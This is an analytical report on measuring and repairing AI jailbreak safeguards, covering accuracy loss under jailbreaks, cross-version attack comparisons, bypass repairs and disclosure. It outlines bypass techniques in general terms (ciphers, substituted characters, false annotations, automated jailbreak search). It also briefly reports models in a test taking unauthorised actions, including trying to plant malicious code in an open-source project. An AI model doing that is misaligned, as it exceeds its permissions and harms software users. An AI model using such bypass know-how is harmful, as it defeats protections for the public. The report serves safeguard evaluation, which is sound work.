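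Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, it scored higher on every question set than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. The stronger models lost less accuracy partly because many of the jailbreaks disguised the text, and these models were better at understanding the disguised text.

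Losses were larger on questions that require more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the question set that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that depended most on recall. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive, because they had only five sets and these also differed in other ways. Longer jailbreaks also tended to cause larger losses.

These averages probably understate the damage to the model's knowledge, because a model can guess some multiple-choice answers correctly, scoring about 25% when there are four options. A fall from 85% to 55% is therefore a loss of about a third of the model's accuracy but half of its advantage over guessing. Real misuse also involves long projects, and in a preliminary test on an agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40% on a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training.

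That 40% seems to conflict with OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, where the best universal jailbreak reduced performance on long cybersecurity tasks by only 0.6 percentage points. The models and tasks differ, but a simpler explanation is that Zhu and colleagues averaged over several jailbreaks, while OpenAI reported the best one from a huge search, which is also the one an attacker would use.

In the same study, the best jailbreak did much better than the average one. It came from UK AISI's automated search method, reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only 2%, and got past Anthropic's classifier 92% to 100% of the time on the three models that had one. Some other jailbreaks got past the classifier more than half the time but reduced the model's ability by about a third, and most of the rest rarely got past it. The team measured evasion with 25 harmful prompts, so each prompt was worth four percentage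 points.

For most of these jailbreaks, either the classifier blocked the attack or the attack made the answer worse. Developers can't rely on attacks making answers worse, because the automated method evaded the classifier without doing so, and attacks that evaded the classifier better didn't reduce accuracy more. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not assume, in a safety case (their argument that a model is safe to release), that jailbreaks make the model much less capable. All four researchers work at Anthropic, so this conclusion goes against their employer's interest.

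Results for successive models should therefore include how much ability each model keeps when jailbroken, along with the time or cost of finding the jailbreak. If testers take ten hours to break each of two models, but the first loses half its ability when jailbroken and the second loses none, the second model's safeguards give much less protection.

### Old and new attacks on old and new models

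Any fixed set of attacks gets easier to resist over time. Developers patch attacks that circulate publicly, and once a test set is public, its prompts can end up in training data. A model may then refuse those prompts but be no harder to jailbreak in other ways. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* ranked models on 1,000 human-written prompts, and the company has marked it as deprecated since January 2025.

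If the success rate rises after testers update the set of attacks, either the safeguards got worse or the attacks got better. MLCommons (2026) plans to revise the list of attack types behind its jailbreak benchmark as new ones emerge, "while preserving longitudinal stability". Those aims conflict unless testers run both the old and new versions on the same model.

The way to do this is to run both sets of attacks on both models. Suppose the results, as attack success rates, are these:

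| | 2026 model | 2027 model |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 attacks | 40% | 5% |
| 2027 attacks | 60% | 30% |

A tester who used each year's attacks only on that year's model would report a small improvement, with the attack success rate falling from 40% to 30%. A tester who used the 2026 attacks on both models would report an eightfold improvement, from 40% to 5%. The full table shows that the attacks also improved, because the success rate against the 2026 model rose from 40% with the 2026 attacks to 60% with the 2027 attacks. The newer model halved the success rate of the 2027 attacks, from 60% to 30%. The much larger fall for the 2026 attacks suggests that the developer had trained against those attacks specifically.

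The table is fair only if the attacks favour neither model. Attacks developed by trial and error on the 2026 model tend to work best on it, which makes its successor look more robust than it is. OpenAI acknowledged this bias when it tested GPT-6 Astra with prompts written to beat earlier models. The expert behind FAR.AI's 500 combinations didn't tailor them to any particular model, which largely avoids the problem. Testers should also keep some attacks secret so that developers can't train on them before the next round.

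Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on two successive xAI models. In biology, ten of the expert-guided combinations were universal on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more overall. A single total would not have shown the improvement in biology.

The same attacks produced no universal jailbreaks on the latest Claude and GPT models or their predecessors, so the results can't show whether the newest safeguards are stronger. FAR.AI plans to revise its methods periodically and add harder attacks that adapt to the target. If it also runs the harder attacks on the July 2026 models, the results before and after the change will be comparable.

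The same approach works for human testers. Suppose testers took eight hours to break last year's model when it was new, and this year's testers take two hours to break that model and 16 hours to break its successor. For this year's testers, the new model is eight times as hard to break as the old one. Comparing the 16 hours with the original eight would show only a doubling, because it would miss the fourfold improvement in the testers' skills or tools. Half the testers should start with each model, because what they learn on one may help with the other. They should also avoid any jailbreak of the old model that has become public since its release, because using it would make the old model look weaker than it was.

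Testers can retest an older closed model only if its developer keeps the whole system working. The developer would have to save the classifiers, monitors and policies as well as the model, then let testers use them again a year later. The model's name alone doesn't identify the system, since Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers without renaming the model. Outsiders can store an open-weight model themselves, but not any safeguards its developer runs around a hosted version.

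Other researchers can check a series only if they can see the results behind the averages. Gray Swan lets anyone reuse its tracker's results with attribution, and it can learn about new kinds of attack from its more than 23,000 red-teamers. It could keep a set of attacks secret while publishing the grades given to the answers, the number of attempts and the exact version of each system.

Small improvements would still take a lot of work to detect. If testers jailbreak each model at a constant rate, they need about 33 jailbreaks of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the time per jailbreak. At 38 hours per jailbreak for the older model and 76 for the newer one, that takes about 3,800 hours of testing, slightly more than participants spent on Anthropic's public challenge.

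Testers can detect much larger changes with far less data. If two models are equally hard to break, testers succeed at a constant rate, and they run one search on each model, there is about a 2.4% chance (1/41) that the search on the newer model takes at least 40 times as long. The 40-fold difference that AISI measured is therefore unlikely to be luck alone, though the public attack on the older model may explain part of it.

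## What happens after a bypass is reported

Developers can usually block a specific jailbreak once outsiders report it. Blocking the next one is much harder, and a tester may build it by changing a few details of the first. OpenAI and Anthropic both repaired safeguards in 2026 after outsiders bypassed them, but the public evidence about how well those repairs worked is patchy.

### OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

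After AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, OpenAI updated them several times. It gave AISI a version to check, but a configuration fault in that version kept AISI from verifying that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* mentions the fault without describing it. Neither that document nor Digital Watch's account of AISI's findings mentions a second attempt at verification.

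Expert red-teamers in separate campaigns had also found jailbreaks, and OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all the "verified high-severity" ones. It does not say the same about AISI's jailbreak. FAR.AI later failed to break GPT-5.5 with static attacks, but that is weak evidence about whether a close variant of AISI's attack would still work.

A proper check of the repair needn't have taken long. If the repaired system were as weak as before, and experts found jailbreaks at a constant rate of one every six hours, they would have only about a 5% chance of finding none in 18 hours (e^−3 ≈ 0.05). Two or three days of work by AISI without finding a jailbreak would therefore have been decent evidence that the repair had helped, although the six-hour rate comes from a single jailbreak and could be very inaccurate.

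AISI tested some of the repairs to GPT-5.6 by attacking the system again after OpenAI made changes. It found universal jailbreaks in every round, so none of the repairs it tested was enough to prevent them. OpenAI says that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that AISI reported. This is more cautious than its claim to have mitigated all the findings of the four private testing organisations. OpenAI doesn't mention an outside test of the last repairs. AISI's forecast that more testing would find similar jailbreaks is the closest thing to an independent assessment of them.

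### The new classifier for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to fix Fable 5 quickly, since the model was off the market. Within 18 days of the government's order, Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

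It is hard to tell how broadly this repair works, because Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts it made, or whether they used new wordings and new code or only repeated Amazon's examples. The classifier probably covers the technique fairly broadly, since it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which a filter that matched only a few specific prompts would be unlikely to do. But its coverage may be crude, and Anthropic hasn't said how much false alarms increased.

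CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. Anthropic reports that CAISI judged the safeguards favourably as a whole, which doesn't confirm the 99% figure. CAISI praised both versions, so its verdict also doesn't show how much the repair improved them. Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon, whose researchers would be the natural people to retest the technique, but it doesn't mention a retest by them.

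The repair may have done more harm than good. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work, blocking the technique would have hindered attackers very little, while programmers who wanted to fix insecure code lost some of Fable 5's help. The best argument for the repair is that nobody had shown publicly how much further the bypass could go.

Developers can later reduce the false alarms that a hurried safeguard causes. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company loosened the block in August. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 then passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic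 has promised to refine the cyber classifier too, but such a large cut was presumably easier in biology because the original block was so broad.

Developers need to retest a safeguard after loosening it, just as they do after repairing it. Anthropic checked that the new biology classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement includes no jailbreak results. FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak on Fable 5 in July, but the broader classifier was still in place then, so that result may no longer hold.

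### Patching a prompt, a technique or the design

Some repairs are meant to stop a wider range of attacks than others, and a test that suits a narrow repair is far too easy for a broad one.

| What the developer changes | What the repair should stop | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The response to one prompt | That prompt and trivial rewordings | Rerun the prompt on every new version |
| The response to a technique | The same trick with other wordings, requests and languages | Try variants that played no part in making the repair |
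| The design of the safeguards | A whole class of attacks, including some that nobody has tried yet | Give old and new testers fresh time to search, and publish the hours |

In 2025, AISI and CAISI attacked successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic's repairs ranged from patching a single flaw to restructuring the safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that certain false annotations could get a request past the classifiers entirely, and that the company patched this flaw. Testers also disguised requests with ciphers and substituted characters, so Anthropic improved its detection of disguised content, whatever the encoding. The testers then built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in a way the classifiers missed, and Anthropic restructured the safeguards instead of patching that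 one attack.

Anthropic doesn't describe the new structure in that announcement. But its exchange classifier was a redesign aimed at a similar weakness, and bounty participants found about half as many high-risk jailbreaks per query on it as on the old design. If the rate hadn't changed, participants would still have found that few in a test of that size about 21% of the time. The statistical evidence that this sensible redesign helped is therefore weak, even though it was tested far more than most repairs are.

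Partial repairs are an old problem in machine learning. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that patches for machine learning systems often fix a vulnerability only partly and can be expensive or reduce performance. Engineers can often find and rewrite the faulty lines in ordinary software, but data shapes a model's behaviour, so its faults are harder to locate exactly.

To show that a repair generalises, a developer could train it on some of the reported variants, hold out the rest, and publish the results for both. If the repair blocks 99% of the variants used in training but only 40% of the others, it has mostly learned those specific examples. The developer should also publish the false-alarm rate before and after the repair, to show that it doesn't just block more requests overall.

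Results also depend on who writes the test. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI improved its robustness training in areas where earlier models had refused too little or too much. On OpenAI's own biology evaluation, unsafe answers to the most severe requests fell from 5.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% with Astra, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. On these figures d′ rises from about 3.9 to 4.9, a sign that Astra is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones as well as stricter, but d′ didn't rise on SecureBio's prompts.

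Besides the disagreement over which requests are dangerous, one possible reason is that OpenAI took its test prompts from the same kinds of sources as its training data. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to similar prompts.

Later updates can also undo a repair. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes rerunning old jailbreaks for GPT-6.2 Astra. This catches repairs that have stopped working, but developers also need new searches to look for gaps the repairs never covered. Jailbreak resistance slipped during work on Astra, which suggests that developers need to repeat both kinds of test for every version.

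### What outside testers need

Testers find more when they have good access. In 2025 Anthropic gave government testers models with protections ranging from none to the full set of safeguards. They could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against each added layer. The unprotected versions also helped them score how much harmful detail a jailbreak obtained. Anthropic also supplied lists of known weaknesses and live classifier scores, and the teams were in touch daily at critical times.

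AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from September 2025, confirms that Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a third-party summary, describes AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards as a continuing programme that began in May 2025 and wasn't tied to a single launch. Continuing programmes make retesting easier because the people who found a weakness are still there to test the developer's repair.

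Testers also need time with the version that will ship. OpenAI kept changing GPT-5.6's safeguards while hired testers attacked them. It could have left the system unchanged for a final week of testing, which would have delayed the launch slightly.

Whether the public hears about a failed or missing check depends on who is allowed to publish. AISI published its own evaluation of GPT-5.5, including the fact that it couldn't verify the repair. Four private organisations tested GPT-5.6, but the public knows their work only through OpenAI's brief summary, which doesn't name them. Testers who need the developer's approval to publish can't easily correct such a summary if they think it is too favourable.

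Because uninvited testing looks just like an attack, the people who do it may lose their accounts and may worry about being sued. HackerOne's *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026) asks for robust protections for researchers who act in good faith. HackerOne sells bounty programmes and so has an interest in more people testing, but the request is reasonable. Without protection, careful independent testers who identify themselves and report what they find are the most likely to stop.

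Some companies make it difficult to report a bypass privately. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established arrangements for disclosure. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) reports that vendors also differ in whether they treat AI-specific weaknesses as vulnerabilities, and cites a case in which even major providers were slow to respond to a report.

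### What companies have promised

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised the US government that designated officials would get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic's engineers available to help. It also promised to tell the officials about significant jailbreaks and to share its fixes so that others can test them independently. Anthropic said it would also take part in a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities set up under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026.

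The promise to share repairs is the most useful of these, because it would let outsiders do the retest that AISI missed with GPT-5.5. However, it doesn't commit anyone to publishing the results. In its August 2026 plans for Astra, OpenAI promised only that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model's capabilities. A capability test can run with the safeguards off, so this promise alone doesn't guarantee that outsiders will test the safeguards.

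Developers can also withdraw voluntary access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. This didn't break the June promises, which were made to the US government. Anthropic had recently paused some outside cyber evaluations after models in an AISI test took unauthorised actions, including trying to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. That may be why it declined, but Ticong reports no explanation from either side.

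The decision probably makes AISI's work on safeguards harder. Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.1 but fewer restrictions. AISI can attack Fable 5.1 as any customer can, but without Mythos 5.1 it will have more trouble judging how much of the model's ability a jailbreak unlocks. AISI also lost the chance to report weaknesses before the public could use Fable 5.1.

Anthropic argues that rules on government involvement belong in "strong regulation" that applies equally to every frontier developer. For safeguard testing, such rules would need to cover which version is tested and the retest after a repair, because a right to early access alone would not have solved AISI's problem with GPT-5.5.

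### Bounties for safeguard bypasses

Bounty programmes can bring in many more testers than a government institute employs. In September 2025 AISI and the NCSC published guidance on running them, *From bugs to bypasses*. It adapts established practice for software vulnerabilities and, according to Professional Security, draws on AISI's experience of judging a Gray Swan competition.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* sets out the main advice. The developer should define the scope so that participants know what counts as success. It should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders, or it will pay them to rediscover those weaknesses. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce. Because a model's output varies between runs, a good report would include how often the jailbreak worked.

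AISI and the NCSC warned that sorting through reports can take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They left open how to judge severity, how developers should fix what participants find, and how companies should cooperate when one attack works on several models. The rating scales of 2026 are an attempt to answer the first question, but the other two remain open. In June, for example, Anthropic promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks but didn't mention warning other developers whose models might have the same weakness.

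Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when the model returned, and said a team would monitor reports around the clock. It promised to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity. OpenAI also has a round-the-clock response programme. If both companies published the time from each report to a working repair, outsiders could see whether these teams help.

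### How much to publish

There is a strong case against publishing a working jailbreak, because anyone can reuse it. AISI's tester used a public attack to break one model in ten minutes. In ordinary software, researchers often wait for a patch and then publish the details. Publishing after a patch is less safe with AI models, because close variants of the attack may still work.

AISI and CAISI built a system that improved a less effective jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards step by step into an effective universal one. Someone with similar tools could presumably do the same with a published jailbreak that the developer had only partly blocked. OpenAI leaves details that might help attackers out of its public documents and keeps them in an internal safeguards report.

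Outsiders can't check weaknesses and repairs that stay secret. Readers of OpenAI's public summary have to trust the OpenAI employees who read the full report and judged the company's safeguards good enough. Secrecy also made the dispute over Fable 5 worse, because hardly anyone outside the dispute could read Amazon's report and judge who was right.

Most of the information outsiders need to check a repair would be of little use to an attacker. A developer could publish the general class of the attack, how many hours it took to find, the exact version tested, the success and false-alarm rates before and after the repair, and who did the retest. It could give the prompts themselves to AISI or CAISI, and to other developers whose models might be vulnerable. For the Fable 5 repair, this would have meant adding a few numbers to the 99% figure and letting CAISI publish its own findings.
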